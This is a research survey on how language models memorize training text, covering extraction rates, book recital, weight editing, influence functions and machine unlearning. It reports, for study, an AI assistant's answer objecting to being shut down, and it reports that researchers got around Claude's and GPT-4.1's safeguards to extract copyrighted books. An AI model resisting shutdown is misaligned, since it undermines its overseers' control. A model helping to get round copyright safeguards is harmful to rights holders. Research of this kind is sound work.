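Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the public dataset the models had trained on. They included many passages that the Pile repeats, because a random sample would contain very few. Given the opening of a passage, a model ten times larger reproduced an extra 19 per cent of the continuations. The share reproduced also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the Pile. The largest model reproduced 33 per cent of continuations when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 per cent when prompted with 450. Some memorized text therefore appears only when the prompt already contains a lot of it.

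To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different dataset. A GPT-2 model completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases.

The 40 per cent applies to a sample with a lot of repeated text, not to the Pile as a whole. From random samples, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1 per cent of the Pile. A different kind of model, trained to fill in gaps in text, reproduced 3.5 per cent of passages with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size reproduced 53.6 per cent. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also found that memorization rises with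 the logarithm of both model size and repetition, but like the earlier study it tested only models of up to about 6 billion parameters.

Short continuations are particularly weak evidence of memorization because a good model can often guess them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data, does this. The paper compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.5 per cent of the training passages but also about 1.8 per cent of the new ones, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

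They then looked at the probability of each 50-token continuation, not just whether the model produced it. They set a threshold that about 0.1 per cent of the new passages would exceed. After subtracting that 0.1 per cent, they found signs of memorization in 2.6 per cent of the training passages, more than three times as many as the model had reproduced.

### How much fits

To find the most that a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to generalize from. As the researchers added data, the amount the models memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the size of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

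This figure does not apply to every transformer. Using a similar method, Song and Ye measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in the small transformers from their grokking experiments.

Even at the higher figure, a large language model would have room for only a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. But a single book would take up little of that capacity. If a general model needs 3 bits to specify each token, a novel of 130,000 tokens takes about 390,000 bits, roughly 1/74,000 of the model's capacity. The model could therefore contain thousands of novels even if it had memorized almost none of its training text.

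Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. As the amount of text grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell until it matched the rate for unseen passages. They concluded that the remaining successful extractions came from generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen passages may have included near-copies of training text, and that a failed extraction test doesn't rule out memorization. The objection is fair, and some of Morris and colleagues' own results support its second part. In some cases, a simple test very reliably distinguished training passages from unseen ones, even though the model reproduced none of the passages. Still, their conclusion about extraction is plausible for a typical web page that a model sees once. Famous books are different because copies and quotations of them appear in many places.

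### Whole books

The most detailed measurements of how much book text models store come from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of them on 200 books. Starting about every ten characters in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The table shows, for three of the models, how much of two books lay in continuations above a given probability. All three models' training data included both books.

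| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the whole book dataset, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. It also produced a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. As a check, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1 per cent probability that the study required to count a passage as extracted.

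Cooper and colleagues (2026) set a lower threshold for memorization by comparing each book with a later one by the same author that the model had not trained on. They removed quotations from the later book and used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was in passages that the model would be likely to reproduce in 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorized passages were so improbable that reproducing one would take longer than the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts per second. A developer who tests for memorization only by sampling a model's outputs could therefore miss most of what the model has stored.

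Commercial systems have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four systems in August and September 2025. Their best attempts recovered 95.8 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. They used different settings for each system, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorized. Most attempts across the eleven copyrighted books they tried recovered no more than 10 per cent.

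A more recent and more general claim has weaker support. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of the text of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method cannot support this figure. The method involved giving the models detailed summaries of each excerpt, generating about 100 times as much text as the book contained, and counting any match of five words in a row, anywhere in the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also made no comparison with books the models had never seen, so nobody knows how many of the matches were coincidences. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of memorized text.

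### Recital or reconstruction?

Even an exact match can have several causes. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that Pythia models could reproduce into three groups. They counted a passage as recited if the training data contained at least six copies of it, and as reconstructed if it followed a simple repeating or counting pattern. They called everything else recollected. In every model, most of the passages were recited. The recollected share grew from 4.5 per cent in the smallest model to 11.3 per cent in the largest, which had 12 billion parameters. Reconstruction hardly grew, probably because even the smallest models could continue simple patterns.

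The boundaries between these groups are blurry. Prashanth and colleagues looked for only two kinds of pattern, so some "recollected" passages may follow patterns they didn't check for. Many of these passages were legal or religious texts, which often exist in several slightly different versions. A passage can therefore be rare in its exact form even if the training data contains many close variants.

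Such near-copies contribute to memorization. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) inserted passages into a model's training data and measured how well the model's behaviour revealed their presence, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90. Changing four tokens in the copies lowered it only to 0.87. Even with about a third of the tokens changed, the score was 0.68, higher than the 0.59 for a single exact copy.

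Developers often remove duplicates before training, which reduces verbatim memorization, as Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Black Box*. But near-copies can remain. In one comparison by Carlini and colleagues, removing exact duplicates cut the extraction rate from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for passages with fewer than 35 copies. It did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, perhaps because some copies were missed.

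Near-copies also blur the distinction between exemplars and prototypes. Suppose ten web pages each misquote a different word of the same sentence. At every position, at least nine pages have the right word. A model that learns the most common word at each position will produce the sentence correctly, although none of the pages quotes it correctly. The output is a summary of ten different items, much like the echo in Hintzman's memory model, even though it looks like a stored exemplar.

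### Why memorize at all?

Repetition explains why a model memorizes a famous book, but not why it might memorize something it has seen only once. Feldman argues that the best possible accuracy can require memorizing such examples, because real categories include many rare kinds of item. A set of bird photographs, for example, might contain hundreds of sparrows but only one shoebill. Remembering the label of that one photograph helps if shoebills turn up occasionally in new photographs, but brings almost no benefit if nothing like it recurs. A learner that has seen only one example can't tell which is the case, so its best strategy is to memorize the label either way. The same applies to some wrong labels, which the learner can't distinguish from correct labels on unusual items.

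Feldman analysed a case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fits such examples poorly has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Each image was missing from the training data of about 600 networks, so the researchers could estimate its memorization score without retraining for each image. About 32 per cent of the images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these images from the training data reduced accuracy on new images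 by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by 2.6 points.

That difference is modest, but the effects of individual images are better evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which training on one memorized image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. Most of these test images depended on just one training image, and the two usually looked alike. In these cases, the network generalizes by memorizing an example, as in Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory.

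The argument concerns labels, so it doesn't explain why a language model would recite whole pages. A network can remember that a photograph shows a shoebill without being able to reproduce the photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting evidence from both language and image tasks, but adds that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang found much less memorization on a dataset of handwritten digits, which has many examples of each digit and little variety.

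### Do the weights contain copies?

In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can contain infringing copies of its training data. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that simple prompts could extract. The court ruled that both the extracted lyrics and the lyrics memorized in the weights can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's photographs.

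The courts applied different laws to different models, so both could be right about the facts. A model may contain almost all of one work and nothing recognizable of another, as the results for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* show. A general ruling that weights do or do not contain copies would fit this evidence poorly.

### What recital cannot explain

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so the models had no existing proof to reproduce. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical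 step, so they do not merely imitate mathematical writing.

The proofs do not show that the models work from abstractions alone. Mathematicians often find new proofs by combining techniques they remember from particular older proofs, and a model might do the same. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of their features.

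## Are recited text, facts and reasoning held in different weights?

A language model that can recite a novel may also solve problems whose answers it never saw in training. If the two abilities depend on different weights, a developer could remove the recitation and keep the reasoning. The best evidence that they do comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they removed most recitation from a language model without training on a list of passages to remove.

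### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Their method starts from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises when we change a trained model's weights slightly in one direction (a particular combination of increases and decreases). For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because even a small change to the weights can disrupt exact recital.

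The pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many passages, because each memorized passage is sensitive in a different direction. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, and one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and zero for the other 999, so its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 1 for every passage, but its average is then ten times higher. The directions used for recitation therefore look flatter on average than those used for shared skills.

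A complete table of curvatures would need an entry for every pair of weights, far too many for a large model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each table of weights W, it needs only two smaller tables, one showing how the inputs to W vary together and the other how the error signals at its output do. These supply a set of input directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and a set of output directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. W is then a sum of components, one for each pair of directions:

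W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ · μⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the amount of that component in W. The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest until they account for 60 per cent of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to three of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of ordinary text, though they did use known memorized passages to choose the layers.

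At one layer of the unedited model, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26 per cent more strongly than memorized passages did. Both kinds of text activated both groups of directions, so the separation is a matter of degree.

The edit itself had a much larger effect. The table shows how often the model still recited 48 tokens of memorized web text or the last eight tokens of a famous quotation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

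| Method | Web text recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. It worked on passages similar to those on the list, but much less well on the quotations, which were not on it. The singular-value edit keeps the largest components of each weight table and ignores curvature. It did about as well as the curvature edit here, though clearly worse on quotations in a 1-billion-parameter model. The results are therefore stronger evidence that recital relies on minor components than that curvature is the best way to find them.

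Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its pictures. The edit reduced the share of those pictures that received their memorized random label from 82 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The classifier now used what it had learned about the categories, and gave the correct label for 66.5 per cent of those pictures, although training had never paired them with their correct labels.

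### Facts and arithmetic suffer too

The edit affected some of the language model's other abilities much more than others.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic (Boolean expressions) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Science questions, relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| Trivia, source page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
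| Other facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |

The model could still use a fact in its context but was worse at retrieving one from its weights. In mathematics, the calculation itself often seemed to fail. For one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Not every reasoning test held up as well as the logic tests in the table, and accuracy on a navigation task fell from 70.8 to 62.4 per cent.

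Facts are hard to classify as exemplars or abstractions. "Paris is the capital of France" is one specific piece of information, like an exemplar, but a model that has learned it can use it in sentences that were not in its training data. The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent relative to the unedited model. This may be because curvature is averaged across texts, and only common facts help to predict enough texts for the directions they use to have a noticeable average curvature.

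Merullo and colleagues' edit may separate widely used components from rarely used ones, which is not the same as separating abstractions from exemplars. For example, a model may do arithmetic by recalling individual sums it has memorized, or by using a general method that relies on a few specialized directions in its weights. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They don't claim to have fully removed any memory, and they warn that the model may recite the text again after further training.

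### Recital also uses ordinary language skills

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that a model's general command of language makes a large difference to its ability to recite text. It should make little difference if recited text had its own weights. They continued training two copies of a Pythia model on almost the same data, but repeatedly inserted some new passages into one copy's data. The other copy showed what the model could predict without having seen those passages.

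Huang and colleagues compared two copies of a language model, only one of which had seen and memorized certain passages. The other copy could still predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens. When they transferred internal activity from the first copy to the second, the second could produce the next memorized token or two, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the layer used weights that had not been trained on the passage. In a few early layers only about 30 per cent did, so those layers probably do store some information about particular passages.

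Another test replaced the activity at each point in a prompt with activity from unrelated text. Many of the later tokens in the recited passage stayed the same, because they depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. The model seems to memorize some tokens and predict the rest as it would in any text. This may also be why models from later in training, which were better at language, memorized longer stretches of the same passages.

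Earlier experiments may have made removal look too easy by using random strings. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories and repeated either 100 ordinary stories or 100 stories with random strings attached. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated text. Removing ordinary stories damaged the models' general ability more than removing random strings, which have little in common with other text. Even the Goodfire edit affected ordinary language, raising perplexity by 20 per cent.

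The memorized information may be concentrated in a few tokens of each passage. To measure this, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, applied Morris and colleagues' comparison to one token at a time, using a reference model that had seen less of the text. In "The code for the garden gate is 4829", both models can predict "is", but only a model that has seen the sentence is likely to predict "4829". Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the tenth of tokens with the largest gains over the reference model accounted for between 30 and 89 per cent of the total gains. Zhang and colleagues built a correction that acts while the model writes, but only when the model's internal activity resembles its activity at such tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this cut the share of test passages recited from 89 to 7 per cent, but raised perplexity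 by half. The correction leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch it off can make the model recite the passages again.

### A few neurons in many layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found mixed evidence on whether image classifiers store memorized labels in a specific part of the network. They trained the classifiers with wrong labels on a tenth of the images, then reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the wrong labels afterwards, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them. The researchers also switched off neurons, or small groups of them, until the network changed its answer. This took about 5 for a mislabelled image and about 16 for a correctly labelled one.

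The neurons for a memorized label were therefore few but scattered across layers. There may be so few partly because these memories are fragile. A mislabeled picture of a cat still looks like other pictures of cats, so a slight disturbance may be enough to make the network call it a cat again. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) found that the layers involved in memorizing wrong labels also differed between twelve language classification tasks.

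Switching off the neurons behind a recited text could damage other abilities even if each neuron had only one function, because many passages can depend on the same function. For example, reciting *Harry Potter* might use one neuron for dialogue and another for schools, and the model would need both for other books.

### Separating memories during training

Since existing networks mix memories with general skills, some researchers try to keep the two apart from the start. Maini and colleagues gave each training image a small set of neurons that were active only when the network trained on that image, and kept the remaining neurons always active. After training the network on small photographs, they switched off all the image-specific neurons. The network then gave 3 per cent of the wrong labels it had been trained on, down from 99 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 79 to 83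 per cent. Its accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from nearly 100 to 91 per cent. Most of the images it no longer got right were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. The unusual ones are like the lone shoebill in Feldman's argument, which a network has to memorize to get right.

Ghosal and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They first tried a stricter separation, in which repeated passages could change only one group of neurons (the memorization neurons) and all other text could change only the rest (the general neurons). The general neurons then learned nothing from the repeated passages, which made the model worse at language. The two groups also came to depend on each other during training, so removing the memorization neurons damaged the model further.

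Their "memorization sinks" avoid both problems. In their small-scale tests, 70 per cent of the neurons in the layers they modified are always active and learn from every passage. The others form a pool, and each passage activates its own fixed subset whenever it appears. What the shared neurons learn about one passage tends to fade as the model trains on others, as also happened in the study of Pythia's training. The passage's own neurons are active less often, so they keep more of what they learn about it. Developers can switch off the whole pool after training.

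In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did. The method still leaves some memorized text in the shared neurons, and it depends on recognizing each repetition of a passage. It still worked when 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, but much less well when 50 per cent were, so the many near-copies on the web could be a problem. Other researchers use related methods to train dangerous knowledge into removable parts of a model.

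Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, changed how much models memorize without trying to control where. They trained models on a mixture of two losses:

training loss = (1 − α) · standard loss + α · sharpened loss

The sharpened loss exaggerates the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens, so it heavily penalizes a model that doesn't clearly favour the right one. As α rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on test questions that the researchers had planted in the training data improved in all 30 combinations of model and test, while accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed.

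Memorization and generalization can therefore vary separately, at least on these tests, though both might still depend on the same weights. On another dataset, the gap in perplexity between unseen and seen text shrank from 5.7 to 0.6 as α rose, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account because stronger memorization should normally widen the gap. Zhang and Emami don't claim to isolate memorization cleanly from other abilities.

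### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also ask which training documents an answer depends on, without looking for where the model stores them. Influence functions estimate how adding or removing one document would change the probability of an answer, without retraining the model:

influence of document d = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L(d) is the loss on the document, and ∇ means the gradient. H is the curvature of the loss over the training data. Like Domingos's kernel, the formula compares two gradients. The H⁻¹ term emphasizes flat directions, because the weights can move along them without much effect on the loss on other documents.

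Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a refined version of K-FAC. They found that influence was usually spread over many training documents. One test traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential documents included a scene with the computer Hal from a science-fiction novel and a story about a man close to dying of thirst.

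Even so, a document had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A fully abstract record of a fact should not depend on the order in which a document mentions the parts of that fact. This is another sign that networks store facts in a form between exemplars and abstractions.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the technique to compare facts with reasoning. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required a short calculation, such as finding the slope of a line. The table shows how often the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents.

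| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed a procedure instead. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which was not true of most factual questions.

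The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the document sample, they found intermediate answers for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but only three for the slope and equation questions combined. Answers to the slope and equation questions may be missing from the top 500 because the sample contained so few of them. The similar influence across questions is more convincing, because it held for questions that required the same procedure but not for control questions that only looked similar.

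Influence functions may also be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in the weights doesn't always produce a corresponding change in behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had checked their version by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining. This reduced accuracy more than removing random documents did, but they could not repeat the check for the original training.

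More recent experiments teach procedures separately instead of tracing them. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models on abstract procedural data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, to make knowledge and reasoning less entangled. It finds that the two stages teach complementary information.

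Merullo and colleagues left open two explanations for arithmetic, and the tracing results support the one in which the model has learned an abstraction, a procedure it uses for many sums. Few ordinary texts require an exact sum, so the weights for that procedure could still look flat on average. An edit that deletes flat directions would then remove a general skill along with the recited text.

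## What does deleting training examples remove?

If a model has stored a private letter as an exemplar, removing the letter sounds like finding and erasing one record. Researchers first studied unlearning for cases like this because many privacy laws let people demand that organizations delete their personal data. In the European Union, this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). An organization must erase the data "without undue delay", with exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression, public health and scientific research, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

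Deleting the letter from a company's files does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), warned that attacks on a model can reveal personal data from its training set. If a developer used the data unlawfully, authorities might order it to erase some or all of the dataset or retrain the model, according to the law firm CMS in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

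### Retraining as the standard

The most reliable way to remove the letter's influence is to discard the model and train a new one on everything else. This takes too much computation to repeat for every request, so researchers look for faster methods and compare the results with the retrained model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) requires a removal method to produce the same distribution of models as retraining would. It compares distributions because two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, since they start from different random weights and take the examples in a different order.

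Many methods aim only to come close to this standard. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues give, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if the following holds for every training set, every forget set and every group R of possible models:

P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

P(unlearned model is in R) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in R) + δ

For example, R could be the set of models that can recite the letter. Suppose δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105. If 10 per cent of retrained models can recite the letter, the share of unlearned models that can recite it must be between about 9 and 11 per cent. A δ above zero allows a small extra difference, so an outcome that retraining never produces may still occur after unlearning with probability up to δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the removal is exact.

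The definition does not require a model to fail on the forget set. A retrained model might still complete "Yours" with "sincerely" at the end of the letter, because it has seen many other letters. The unlearned model should then do the same.

Some models meet the approximate definition without any removal. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can change the distribution of models. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a developer who trained this way can leave the model unchanged when asked to remove one example. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this solution because they want exact removal, and the example may still have a small influence. If no example had any influence, the model would have learned nothing. The guarantee also weakens for larger requests. In the simplest case, ε grows in proportion to the number of examples, so an ε of 0.1 for one example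 becomes 3 for thirty, which allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of up to e³, or about 20.

### Giving each example a place

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for exact removal by limiting which parts of the system each example can affect. They split the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each, sharing no information between models. A vote over the models' outputs then decides the answer for each new item. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also adds each shard's data in slices during training and saves a copy of the model before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the deleted example was added.

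With 20 shards and 50 slices, deleting one example could be up to (50 + 1) × 20 / 2 = 510 times faster than retraining on everything. Much of this speedup disappears with more deletions, since eight random examples fall into six or seven different shards on average. In tests, the method was 4.63 times faster for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on these simple tasks. On ImageNet, the method was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and the model's top five guesses included the correct label 19.45 percentage points less often.

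Accuracy falls because each model trains on only a few examples of each category. Voting probably lowers accuracy further on rare items. In Feldman's example of a dataset with a single shoebill, at most one of the 20 models can have memorized the bird, and the other 19 can outvote it. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points by starting from a model already trained on other data, but the developer can't delete examples from that earlier training in the same way.

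The guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the model. If they react to its answers, their requests may depend on how the examples were randomly assigned to shards, in which case removal is no longer exact. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for such requests by drawing each shard independently of the others.

### Removing examples or removing what they taught

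Even exact removal may leave the model able to do everything it could before. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish two tasks that researchers had called unlearning. Untraining removes only the influence of the examples in the forget set, so its reference model is trained on all the other data. Concept unlearning removes everything the model learned about a topic or behaviour. Its reference model is trained on data without any examples of the concept, including those outside the forget set.

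A dataset of shapes, including many circles and only a few stars, illustrates the difference between untraining and concept unlearning. The original model classifies every shape correctly, and the forget set contains two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles, because it can learn about circles from the ones that remain. It no longer recognizes the star, because too few other stars remain to learn from. After concept unlearning of circles and stars, the model gets all the circles and stars wrong, whether or not they were in the forget set.

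The outcome of untraining depends on the listed examples' memorization scores, as Feldman defined them, and on their cross-influence. For training item i and another item j,

cross-influence of i on j = P(right on j after training on all the data) − P(right on j after training on all the data except i)

If the forget set has little influence on how the model performs on those examples or any others, untraining leaves the model unchanged. If it strongly influences performance only on its own examples, as with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair", the model loses only those examples. If it also strongly influences performance on other examples, as with the only shoebill in the training set, the model gets worse at those too.

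Near-copies in the training data can make an example's own influence small, just as exact copies do. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 originals, each with four near-copies that had one token of the answer changed.

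Training on a unique record lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average. For a record with near-copies, the reduction was only 0.50, because about two of the four near-copies were usually in the training data anyway. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies much more closely, scoring 0.36 on a standard measure of similarity, compared with 0.07 for unique records. A developer could therefore delete one version of a text, perfectly match a model retrained without that version, and still have a model that reproduces most of the text. To prevent this, the developer would have to find the other versions too.

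Untraining and concept unlearning coincide when the forget set includes every training example of the concept. If a model learned a recipe for a nerve agent from only three documents, and could not have worked it out from anything else, untraining those documents would remove the recipe. But developers rarely know that their forget set is complete. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Shashwat Goel and colleagues in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples in the training data.

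### Deleting from a summary

The shard method works because the developer still has the training data and earlier copies of the model. Many removal methods for language models use only the finished model and the forget set, since processing the rest of the training data again would take a lot of computation and the data may not be available. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that such methods cannot always match retraining. A model that keeps only a summary of its training data may have discarded the information needed to correct that summary when examples are removed.

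Even an average can have this problem. Suppose one group has 2 dogs and another has 200. Both groups have an average height of 50 centimetres, and each includes a dog 40 centimetres tall. Removing that dog raises the average to 60 centimetres in the first group and about 50.05 in the second. Someone who knows only the old average and the deleted dog's height can't tell which new average is right. (In the earlier example with eight cards, we could update the prototype only because we still had the other cards.) Radić and colleagues prove a similar result for ridge regression, a standard statistical method, where the correct update also depends on how many examples there were.

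To delete an example from an average, a learner only needs to have stored the count as well. Other summaries require storing much more. Radić and colleagues consider a learner that divides a line of whole numbers into two categories, with A on the left and B on the right. It stores only the boundary, which it puts halfway between the highest A and the lowest B. The table shows two small datasets on a line from −10 to 10, before and after deleting one B item at −9.

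| | A items | B items | Boundary before | Boundary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | −10 | −9, −9 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Dataset 2 | −10 | −9, 10 | −9.5 | 0 |

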